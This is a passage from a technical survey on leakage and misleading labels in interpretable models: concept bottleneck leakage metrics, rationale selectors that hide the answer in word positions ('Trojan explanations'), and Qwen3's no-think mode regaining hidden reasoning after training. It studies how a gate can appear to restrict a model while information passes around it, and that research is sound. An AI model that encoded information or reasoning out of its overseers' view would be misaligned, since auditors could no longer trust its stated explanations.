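| TabularToy | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| dSprites | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0.000 and 0.674 |

One of the two 3dshapes models loses 67 percentage points of accuracy when it receives the true concepts instead of its own predicted ones, although both models look perfect in ordinary use. The two leakage scores together identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

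Parisini and colleagues then trained a range of models on each of eight datasets and correlated the leakage scores with the intervention score. For concepts-task leakage, the correlation ranged from 0.49 on images of skin lesions to 0.84 on a version of 3dshapes and was statistically significant on all eight datasets. For interconcept leakage, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in intervention score between models, so on these medical images the leakage score is a rough guide to what an intervention will do.

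Some causes of leakage are easy to anticipate. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a last stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Placing greater emphasis on predicting the concepts correctly during training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

### Scores that are not zero when nothing leaks

Before these scores, researchers mostly used the oracle impurity score (OIS) and the niche impurity score (NIS). For OIS, the tester trains a small network to predict each true concept from the model's number for another concept, then compares how well this works with how well the other concept's true value predicts it. NIS does something similar with groups of concepts.

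Parisini and colleagues computed the scores for models with hard concepts and separately trained stages, which have no leakage under their definition. Their own two scores did not differ significantly from zero. OIS was above zero on every dataset, and about as high as for models known to leak. This is probably because OIS counts any difference in predictability, so a concept that has become less informative than its true value also raises the score. NIS was also very high for these models.

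The concepts-task score had a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets, but the interconcept score did so on only five, although Parisini and colleagues state that both scores outperform OIS on all eight. OIS may rank models better than its misplaced zero suggests. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) found rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 between OIS and a direct estimate of unwanted information.

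The misplaced zero makes some recent results hard to interpret. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty on the information that concepts contain about the input, and measures leakage with OIS and NIS. On bird images, the penalty lowered the OIS of a soft, jointly trained model from 4.69 to about 2.0. But a hard model with separately trained stages and no penalty scored 3.77, so the penalized soft model appears to leak less than a model that can't leak under Parisini and colleagues' definition.

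The intervention results of Galliamov and colleagues are better evidence. As they corrected more groups of concepts, the accuracy of penalized models rose steadily, while the accuracy of soft, jointly trained models without the penalty dipped partway through. The reason for this difference is less certain. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, the penalized versions kept more information about the input than the unpenalized ones, even though the penalty is designed to reduce that information. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the unpenalized models had also discarded useful information.

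### Different definitions of the same leak

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use conditional mutual information instead of a difference. Their measure is

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c),

the information that all the predicted concepts together provide about the answer beyond all the true ones. They train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict it from both ĉ and c, then subtract the losses. Each loss can be too high, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

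In the either-or example, this measure is exactly zero. The two true concepts determine the answer, so nothing can add information about it, even if the first concept's number has become a copy of the answer and its concepts-task score is 0.62. Makonnen and colleagues measure whether the concept layer as a whole contains unnamed information, while the concepts-task score measures whether a single concept's number contains more information about the answer than its name implies.

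The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a true concept provides 0.3 bits about the answer, and the predicted concept loses 0.2 of these bits but gains 0.2 from elsewhere in the input. The total is unchanged, so the concepts-task score is zero, but the conditional measure can still detect the 0.2 bits gained. For the same reason, conditional probing found more information in ELMo than subtraction did.

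Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled how many input features could leak. In nearly every configuration, the estimates fell as the leak shrank. They were most stable when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. Negative estimates, which are impossible for the true quantity, appeared only in the smallest setting. These tests support using the measure to compare models, but they don't establish that an estimate of, say, 0.2 bits is accurate.

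None of these measures can detect a path that avoids the concepts completely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed Parisini and colleagues' scores for four types of model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a concepts-task score of 0.052, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. An energy-based version scored 0.002, which looks almost perfect, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The concepts-task score is nevertheless becoming a standard, and *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, uses it to measure leakage. A tester has to clamp the concepts to detect a path around them.

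*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test for leakage that doesn't require estimating bits. The tester shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the answer, then retrains the model. If the retrained model still answers correctly more often than chance, it must be passing on information that the labels don't contain. A model whose last stage read continuous concept values failed this test, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A design may leak more in this test than it does when trained on informative labels.

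### Is leakage always a fault?

According to Almudévar and colleagues, ordinary concept bottleneck models have no bottleneck, because training optimizes each number to predict its concept without penalizing any other information it holds. A number or vector that encoded the entire input would still satisfy the training objective, as long as the concept could be read from it.

They tested this by leaving some properties of the images off the concept list and estimating how much the internal representation revealed about those properties beyond what the listed concepts did. They then added a penalty that trains each part of the representation to be predictable from its concept alone. The table compares ordinary models with models trained with the strongest penalty. "Leaked" is the share of uncertainty about the unlisted, task-relevant properties that the representation removes.

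| Dataset | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

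The artificial scenes are strong evidence for the argument. Their listed concepts contain little information about the answer, so most of the ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy came from information outside the concepts. The photographs are weaker evidence, because the penalty removed little of the leakage on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary models leaked little on the other two datasets.

The ordinary models also kept information that was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, for example, the representation removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. Even the mildest penalty reduced this to zero. At least some leakage is therefore a by-product of ordinary training that does not improve accuracy.

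Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage when the concept list is incomplete, so that I(Y;X|C), the information the input holds about the answer beyond the concepts, is well above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information is enough to make up for the missing concepts and the information about each concept stays in a separate part of the representation, the part that a concept intervention changes. A doctor could then correct a concept without destroying other information.

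To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalizes wrong answers when every concept has its true value. The main test compared two models using 22 of the 112 bird concepts. One had 500 extra, unlabeled numbers alongside the concepts. The other had only the concepts, and its stages were trained separately.

| | With 500 extra numbers | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
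| Concept prediction (AUROC) | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model's answers. A model with the same extra numbers but without the added training term barely responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model's last stage used for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the leaky model and the concepts-only model. The average was 4.45 for two concepts-only models that differed only in their random starting point, and 2.01 for a leaky model without the added term.

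These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. The overlap in weights is less convincing evidence that the two models reach their predictions in the same way, because 500 small weights can together have more effect than the five largest. The small weights evidently contributed a lot here, since the leaky model after several corrections was more accurate than the concepts-only model with every concept corrected. The leaky model must therefore have been using information outside the concept list.

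Improvement after a correction can be misleading in some designs. A concept embedding model represents each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the vector that matches the true value. Parisini and colleagues found that training with random corrections can put more information about the answer into the matching vector. Correcting the concept then improves the answer partly because it selects a more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. They found this effect on two of five datasets, including the bird images. The effect doesn't explain Espinosa Zarlenga's main result, because each concept in that model is a single number, which a correction overwrites.

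Much of the dispute comes from using "leakage" for failures of different claims. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments support the difference claim, since changing a concept changes the answer, usually for the better. They also show that the sole-channel claim is false for that model, as Almudévar and colleagues showed for ordinary ones. A doctor who wants to correct mistakes may reasonably prefer the leaky model, which is 26 points more accurate. An auditor who reads the 22 concepts as the reason for an answer would be wrong about many of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concepts can still partially explain an answer, and that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the correct answer even in a model without leakage. But the concepts in a model without leakage do fully account for the answer that model gives, even when it is wrong, and an auditor needs that account.

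If a design keeps the extra information in separate numbers, a tester can measure how much the model relies on it. The tester fixes the concepts at their true values, replaces the extra numbers with those from another image, and counts how many answers change.

### What a figure in bits leaves out

A concepts-task score compares the concepts with the correct answer, not with the answer the model gives. Like a successful probe, it shows that information is available but not that the model uses it. The 0.085 bits in the running example were measured from the model's behavior, so the information did reach the output. But if the hard questions were also longer, the bypass may have responded to length rather than difficulty, and the figure would be the same.

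Leakage in bits also doesn't show which kind of question gets more deliberation. Suppose that, with the gate shut, the model deliberated at length on 30% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones, instead of the reverse. The mutual information would still be 0.085 bits and the min-entropy leakage 0.32 bits, even though the bypass would now make the model deliberate at length more often on easy questions, which need it less.

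## When the gate decides behavior but its label is wrong

A gate can completely control behavior and still have a misleading label. The risk is greatest when designers train the part that sets the gate together with the part that reads it. This training usually rewards only the final answer, so the two parts can learn to use any signals that produce a correct one, whatever the designers call those signals. Each gate setting may then have a consistent effect that differs from the one its name suggests.

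Much of the research on private codes concerns selective rationale models, which classify a text in two steps. A selector picks a few words, and a predictor gives an answer using only those words, in their original positions. The selection is a hard gate on the words, and its label is "the words that explain the answer". Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the best-known version in 2016. Because unselected words can't reach the predictor, many researchers accepted the selected words as the explanation.

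Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, gave a simple counterexample. Suppose the selector can work out from the full text whether a review is negative or positive. It keeps only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor ignores the word itself and checks where it stood. Accuracy is perfect and the selection is as short as possible. For the positive review "The foam was gorgeous and lasted all evening", the results would be:

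| Word kept | Answer under the code | Answer the word itself supports |
|---|---|---|
| "evening" (the selector's choice) | positive | neither |
| "The" | negative | neither |

This gate passes the earlier tests. Moving the selection from the last word to the first reverses the answer, so the difference claim holds. Changing the review while keeping the position fixed leaves the answer the same, so the sole-channel claim holds too. The measure D from RouteVerify would also be strongly positive, because a position taken from a negative donor carries "negative". Only the label claim fails, because "evening" doesn't describe the beer.

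*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) formally defines this failure. A selection reveals both the selected words and the fact that the selector chose them. Let v be the selected positions, a the words found there, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions. The selection is "encoding" if the answer y still depends on E_v once the words at v are known to be a. Suppose half of all reviews that begin with "The" are negative, and the selector chooses that word only when the review is negative. Knowing only that the first word is "The" leaves the chance of a negative review at 50%. Knowing that the selector chose it raises the chance to 100%, so the choice adds one bit of information about the answer.

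### Why training produces codes

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that jointly training a selector and a predictor can favor selections that encode the answer over selections of the features that determine it. The result applies when the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many input features as classes, and training penalizes each selected feature. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input, and the predictor infers the answer from which feature, if any, was selected.

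An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can convey up to log2(784) = 9.6 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. When Jethani and colleagues trained an existing method called L2X to select a single pixel, its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time.

A code can also start by accident. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can create a correlation that isn't in the data. For example, commas may be equally common in positive and negative reviews. But if a partly trained selector happens to keep them more often in positive ones, a comma in the selected text predicts "positive". The predictor learns this, and training then rewards the selector for keeping even more commas in positive reviews.

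To show that this can happen, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for accuracy. A predictor trained on these nearly random selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, was right only about 58% of the time on the same selections, which suggests that they contained little evidence.

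The experiment is weaker evidence of a code than these figures suggest. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorized many of the training reviews, whereas a settled code would also work on new ones. The second had learned from complete texts, so it may have missed evidence in fragments. But the experiment still shows that a predictor can reach high training accuracy with almost meaningless selections, so accuracy can be the wrong feedback for the selector.

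### From punctuation to plausible words

Yu and colleagues also looked for codes in trained models. When they allowed the 2016 design only a few words per review, it tended to pick colors, such as "dark-brown/black" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. They suspected the selector had assigned some colors to each class. These choices are only a clue that it used a code, because reviewers may prefer dark beers, which would make color a real reason for the rating.

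Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe a code in which a selector keeps one comma for one class and one period for the other. They try to prevent such codes by making selectors compete. For the class "positive", one selector picks evidence from positive reviews and a second picks evidence for the same class from negative reviews. A third network is trained to tell their selections apart. If the first selector keeps commas, the second can do the same, so commas don't help the third network. The second selector can't as easily copy "gorgeous", which few negative reviews contain. The supporting proof treats a text as a collection of independently occurring words, so it doesn't cover codes based on position.

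*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the wider problem "Trojan explanations", which carry information in a form that their human readers wouldn't expect. The information may be in the pattern of selected positions or in an arbitrary feature such as the number of capital letters. A selector can also signal one class by withholding the evidence for all the others.

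They describe a second failure, the "dominant selector", which is harder to notice. Suppose a film review mentions Iran and says the reviewer was disappointed by the film's length. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor responds reasonably to that word, yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the answer.

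Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the prediction from the full text first, then selecting words that lead the same predictor to the same answer. This rules out both failures because the selection becomes supporting evidence for a decision already made and no longer acts as a gate.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, showed that a selector can encode a review's sentiment in its choice of words to keep. Their selector keeps the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one. It can also keep every relevant word, so the selection looks thorough even though the predictor uses only the opening words.

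They then tested how predictable real selectors are by replacing single words in movie-review sentences with near-synonyms. When the model's answer stayed the same, the selection still changed in 33.5% of cases in one model and 22.6% in another. Graduate students who tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences got 45 of 80 right, close to guessing. Unstable selections don't prove that a code exists, because a selector may switch between equally good words. But people who can't predict a selector's choices are unlikely to notice a code in them.

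By 2025, Liu and colleagues could explain how codes arise in clean data, and they added a new remedy in which an attacker network searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. For example, if the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a period from a negative one. Training then pushes the predictor toward a 50/50 prediction on the words the attacker picks. Adding this to the 2016 design improved the overlap between the selected words and those marked by people in all nine beer-review comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.0 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall).

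Each comparison used a single random seed, but it is encouraging that the results all point in the same direction. The overlap is an imperfect measure, because a selection that combined the right words with a hidden cue would also score well. A successful attack also doesn't prove that there is a code, since a negative review may contain a real compliment.

### Correct programs whose modules do other jobs

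Labels can also be wrong when a gate selects computations instead of words. A neural module network answers a question by running a program made of small networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". The program works like a router with named experts. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against images, it finds the dogs, keeps the black ones, and compares the two counts.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) supplied correct programs for the image task and tested whether each module did the job it was named for. In one example, the network correctly judged a sentence about dogs to be false, but the "find" module had missed a dog because it was also doing part of the "filter" module's job.

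Their measure, module-wise faithfulness, compares each module's output with what a person would expect. People marked boxes around the correct objects for every module in 536 examples. A module selects an object by giving its box a probability above 0.5, and the selection is correct if the box overlaps enough with a marked one. Precision P is the share of selected boxes that are correct, recall R is the share of marked boxes that the module found, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The final score is the average F1 over examples. It can't exceed 0.89, because the modules choose among boxes from a separate detector, which misses some objects.

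| Design | Answer accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Count" has access to image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, and each module sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same as third row, with "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| All these changes to the third design | 68.7% | 0.47 |

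The most accurate design had by far the lowest faithfulness. With access to image features, "count" could perform the earlier modules' tasks, so training did little to make those modules perform them. A simpler "count" could not take over those tasks. Restricting each module to its own words also improved faithfulness, because the internal representation of "car" in "red car" can also contain "red", which lets "find" locate red cars and makes "filter" unnecessary. Pretraining used labeled objects from another dataset to train "find" and "filter" directly on their intended tasks.

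Results on a reading task were similar. The score was based on the negative log of the probability that modules assigned to the correct passages, so lower is better. Training some modules directly on the numbers and dates they should find improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without making answers worse. In a version without supplied programs, removing a module that could answer the question by itself improved the score from 9.5 to 6.9 but made answers slightly worse.

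The best image model reached only about half of the attainable score on average, and scores varied widely. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. Good performance on new kinds of question doesn't show that a model is faithful, because the least faithful image model tended to generalize best. A high score wouldn't rule out a code either, since a module's exact probabilities can carry extra information, as soft concept values can.

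### Tests of the label

The next table lists four tests and shows which of three faulty selectors each test should expose. The first selector uses the first-or-last-word code, the second adds a cue to the relevant words, and the third relies on "Iran" but passes on "disappointed".

| Test | First or last word | Relevant words plus a cue | "Iran" behind "disappointed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for decisive information in what was left out | exposed | missed | exposed if "Iran" predicts the answer |
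| Compare gate patterns across classes | exposed | exposed | missed |
| Replace the predictor with a separately trained one | exposed | missed | probably missed |
| Set the gate by its label | exposed | exposed | missed |

To check whether the gate left out useful information, the tester trains a new predictor on the unselected words. Yu and colleagues did this for a selector that received a prediction of the label before choosing about eight words per beer review. The selector's own predictor was 87.0% accurate, about as good as one that read the full text. But a new predictor trained on the unselected words was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% when the removed words were random, so the selector had evidently left out most of the evidence.

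They then gave a third network only the unselected words and rewarded the selector when that network predicted badly. Its accuracy was 73.6%, while the main predictor still reached 85.3%. The 73.6% may understate how much the unselected words reveal, because it appears to come from the network trained against the selector, and Elazar and Goldberg found that such adversaries can miss information that a new classifier detects. However, people who saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment less accurately with this model (58.0%) than with the 2016 design (63.5%).

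A tester shouldn't use the model's own predictor for this test. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a component that recognizes incomplete texts and changes the model's confidence on them. On movie reviews, this raised a standard score for left-out information from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any selection or any answer to a complete review.

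Even a new predictor can fail to detect a problem when the selection leaves out the input that determined it. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the answer matches a 90% of the time; if c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. The selector keeps a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never keeps c. The two coins left out then contain no information about the answer, so the selection gets a perfect score. Jethani and colleagues describe a medical equivalent, in which a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is informative. A selection that shows only the scan leaves out the blood test result that explains why the scan was chosen.

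To compare gate patterns, the tester trains a classifier on the gate settings alone. Jacovi and Goldberg trained one on only the positions of the selected words. On movie reviews, it predicted the 2016 design's answer 69.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. For a design that trains the selector and predictor separately, the figure was 54.2%. Patterns can differ for harmless reasons, for example if reviewers put their verdict last and review length varies with sentiment. A stricter comparison holds the selected content fixed and tests whether the selector's choice still predicts the class, as in the definition of encoding by Puli and colleagues. They measure this dependence with the conditional mutual information I(E_v; y | x_v = a), averaged over selections, where x_v is the content at positions v. It is zero only if the selection isn't encoding. Their score based on this measure, STRIPE-X,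 detected encoding in a language model's explanations of movie-review sentiment.

The predictor is trained separately so that it cannot learn the code. If correct gate values exist, as they do for named concepts, the tester trains the predictor on them. Word and pixel selections usually have no single correct value, so Jethani and colleagues trained their predictor on random subsets of the input. Training it on the selector's choices would teach it the same code. The table gives their results on handwritten digits.

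| Method | Its own predictor | Separate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X, their own method, also trains its predictor on random subsets, so its selector can't rely on a code that the predictor has learned. The gap between the two columns is more informative than the second column alone. In the coin example, a predictor that uses the selector's rule is right 90% of the time, while one that uses only the selected coin's value is right 70% of the time. That 70% is still higher than the 50% for a selector that always shows c and so encodes nothing in its choice.

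The gap can also be small when the selected words are real evidence for the answer but don't show how the model reached it. Hsia and colleagues had a model classify each movie review, and only then selected the ten words most typical of the predicted class. A separate predictor was 83.7% accurate on these words, compared with 92.5% for the model, and with 100 words the gap almost disappeared.

In the last test, the tester sets the gate as someone who believed its label would. The test is most useful when the label and a suspected code predict opposite answers, as with the dog-and-cat prompts. Suppose a review begins with "Gorgeous" and the tester keeps only that word. The predictor should answer "positive" if the label is right, but "negative" if the gate uses the first-word code. In a similar test, Athmaram and colleagues forced the "nature" path in a router, and nature words became less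 likely. As with any clamp, an unfamiliar value can give misleading results. For example, a predictor that normally gets eight words may fail when it gets only one.

The dominant selector passes this test because its predictor treats "disappointed" as anyone would expect. To show that its label is wrong, the tester has to change the input instead of the gate. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the answer, the selected word was not the only reason for the answer.

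## A full audit of the think/no-think switch

The think/no-think switch is a good gate for trying these tests together because anyone can set it and three research groups have studied it in detail. In think mode, Qwen3 writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. An empty thinking block turns thinking off. Its four tokens are the opening marker, a blank line, the closing marker and another blank line.

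Setting the switch to no-think reduces reasoning but doesn't stop it. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, 30 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Words like "wait", all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, think | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, no-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
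| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

The older model differs from Qwen3 in much more than the switch, so the last row is only a rough guide to what direct answering looks like. Wang and colleagues also had an AI judge read the no-think answers of three Qwen3 models. The judge found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100% of the answers. In one set of AIME24 answers from Qwen3-8B, it found reasoning in 98%, although words like "wait" appeared only 24 times in the whole set. Counting such words misses most of the reasoning the judge found.

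The problem becomes harder when developers train a model further with the switch held at no-think. They do this to gain accuracy while keeping answers shorter than in think mode, and the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This training might teach the model to answer better without long reasoning, or it might bring back the reasoning that the switch was supposed to turn off. Accuracy would rise either way, so measuring it alone can't show which happened. Two studies from autumn 2026 call this return of reasoning "thinking leakage" and try to measure how much of the gain depends on it.

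### The direction between the two modes

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B. They trained each model in no-think mode by three methods. The first, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The second was fine-tuning on written reasoning, and the third was self-distillation, in which the model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They tested the models on 120 competition problems, with 16 answers to each.

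They began with the original model, before this training. Let h_T be its average internal state at layer 20 over the text it writes in think mode, and h_N the average over the text it writes in no-think mode. The direction between the modes is

v = h_T − h_N.

They then measured how far training had moved the no-think average along v. They expressed this drift, Δπ, on a scale where the original no-think average is 0 and the original think average is 1.

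GRPO moved Qwen3-8B's no-think average by about two-thirds of the gap between the modes, almost entirely along v. The think average moved by only a tenth of the gap. Across all the trained versions, those whose movement followed v more closely tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.92).

Learning to write better final answers could also move the internal state. To check for this, Liu and Honavar built a reference direction from the average no-think state to the average state while the model writes its clean solution after thinking. The average drift was 0.02 standard deviations along this direction and 3.15 along v. Training had therefore made the no-think state more like the state during deliberation rather than the state while writing up a solution.

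### Adding the direction and taking it away

To test whether this drift affects accuracy, Liu and Honavar added a multiple of v to the original model's state at every token it wrote in no-think mode. In Qwen3-8B, adding v raised accuracy from 17.8% to 33.5%, and adding 2v raised it to 45.1%. The best trained version reached 47.2%, and the original model in think mode reached 55.7%.

Liu and Honavar conclude that one direction, v, reproduces most of the training gain, 92 to 110% in the three models. But these percentages come from adding 1.5 or 2 times v, while training moved Qwen3-8B by only about two-thirds of v. When they added only as much as training had, accuracy rose by 9.5 points, about a third of the 29.4 points gained in training.

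They also ran the reverse experiment, in which they subtracted each trained model's own drift from its state h at every generated token:

h ← h − Δπ · v.

This lowered the accuracy of the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 34.9%. The two experiments complete a four-run design, with the weights in place of the input:

| | Original position along v | Trained position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 17.8% | 27.3% |
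| Trained weights | 34.9% | 47.2% |

The leakage ratio is the accuracy lost in the bottom row, divided by the total gain:

λ = (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) = 0.42.

Nine trained versions had clearly improved and moved toward the think state. Their leakage ratios ranged from 42% to 79%, averaging 54.5%. As with any four-run design, the top row gives a different share, here 9.5 / 29.4, or 32%. Using the top row for all nine versions gives a range of 28% to 73%. The share is substantial in both orders, but the published range is the higher of the two.

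A high ratio doesn't always mean a large leak. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the drift removed 12.3 points after GRPO, 15.0 after fine-tuning and 12.1 after self-distillation. Self-distillation lost the fewest points but has the highest ratio, 79%, because its total gain was only 15.3 points. GRPO kept the largest gain after the subtraction.

### Whether the subtraction removed reasoning or damaged the model

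Liu and Honavar repeated the subtraction along a random direction and along the reference direction, and accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence in the Qwen models, because the method subtracts whatever drift a model has along the chosen direction, and these models had almost none along either control direction. In Qwen3-8B, the component along the reference direction was 0.07, compared with a total drift of 10.52, so the control subtraction removed almost nothing.

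The reference control is much more informative in MiniCPM4.1-8B, where drift along the reference direction was about half as large as drift along v. Accuracy was 43.6% before either drift was removed, 45.1% after removing the reference drift, and 30.4% after removing the drift along v. The experiments that added a direction to the original models also had a fair control, because the reference direction is longer than v in all three models. Adding it slightly lowered accuracy in each.

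Two MiniCPM versions had moved away from the think state during training and become less accurate. For them, the same procedure added v instead of subtracting it, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points in each. It rose further when Liu and Honavar doubled the dose. These rises are small but in the predicted direction, whereas an intervention that only did damage would have lowered accuracy here as well.

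Subtracting v did some damage, making the models repeat themselves more. In the version with the 79% ratio, the share of answers stuck in repetition rose from 4.8% to 28.2%. Liu and Honavar report that 91% of the accuracy loss remains when they count only answers that ended normally. This figure combines several models, so it gives limited reassurance about the model that repeated itself most.

They also tried an exact clamp, which sets the position along v to the original average at every token. Subtracting a constant lowers the average but lets the position vary from token to token. Over 15 trained versions, the clamp lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and subtracting a constant lowered it by 7.8. The clamp also caused slightly more repetition, perhaps because it removed natural variation. The measured leak therefore depends somewhat on which intervention is used.

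The ratio is harder to interpret because subtracting v also harms the original model, which has no drift to remove. Removing one full gap from the original Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy by 38%, from 17.8% to 11.1%. Removing about two-thirds of a gap from the GRPO-trained version cut its accuracy by 26%. Relative to the amount removed, these losses are almost the same. Liu and Honavar compare the losses in percentage points, which makes the trained model look much more dependent on v. The proportional comparison suggests that v supports mathematical work in any no-think answer, before or after training. This is still compatible with leakage, because the original model already reasons somewhat with the switch closed.

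### Exchanging part of the internal state

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO in no-think mode. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of reflection words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer. The original model in think mode still had a much higher accuracy, 0.74, and used far more reflection words, over a hundred per answer.

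Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the change in weights it had produced by a number c. At c = 3, accuracy reached 0.72 and 51% of answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 no-think answers, and the reward doesn't depend on it. The scaled models had never opened a thinking block, but when they wrote the closing marker, it typically appeared 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% in think mode. This is evidence of the direction in which training changes the model, although models scaled this far are well outside anything training produced. None of the scaled models was more accurate than think mode.

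The main experiment exchanged part of the internal state between the original and trained versions of Qwen3-8B:

1. The original model wrote answers to 128 training questions in no-think mode.
2. The researchers ran the same text through the model twice, once after a think prompt and once after a no-think prompt. Because the text was identical, any difference in the internal state came from the switch.
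3. At each layer, they took the average difference and seven further directions that captured most of the remaining variation. These eight directions form the "think subspace".
4. While one model wrote an answer to a test problem, the other processed the same tokens. At 35 of the 36 layers, the researchers replaced the writing model's component inside the subspace with the other model's component.

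If Q is the matrix of the eight directions, h the writing model's state and h′ the other model's state, the replacement is

h ← h + QQᵀ(h′ − h).

Giving the trained model the original component tests how much of the gain depends on the subspace, and the reverse swap tests how much of the gain the subspace can produce. As controls, Zhu and colleagues also swapped the components along the eight directions in which ordinary no-think states vary most, and along eight random directions. Each model answered 90 problems twice. The trained model got 74 of its 180 answers right and the original got 34, a gain of 40.

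| Part exchanged | Gain removed from trained model | Gain transferred to original model |
|---|---|---|
| Think subspace (8 directions) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Highest-variance subspace (8 directions) | 9 of 40 (22%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Random subspace (8 directions) | −1 of 40 (−3%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Average think direction alone | 9 of 40 (22%) | not reported |

As their main test, Zhu and colleagues planned in advance to compare removal using the think subspace with removal using the high-variance one. The difference is 21 answers. If we treat the 180 answers as independent, a rough 95% interval runs from 4 to 38, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. In the transfer test, the think subspace beats the control by only 10 answers, with an interval from about −7 to 27. The evidence that the gain depends on the subspace is therefore stronger than the evidence that the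 subspace can produce it. The controls have the same number of directions as the think subspace, but they don't match it in the size of the change they make to the state.

### How training weakens a closed switch

The four tokens of the empty thinking block can affect later text only through attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention each of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B gives to those tokens. About 90% of the heads gave them less than 1% of their attention, and only seven heads gave them 10% or more.

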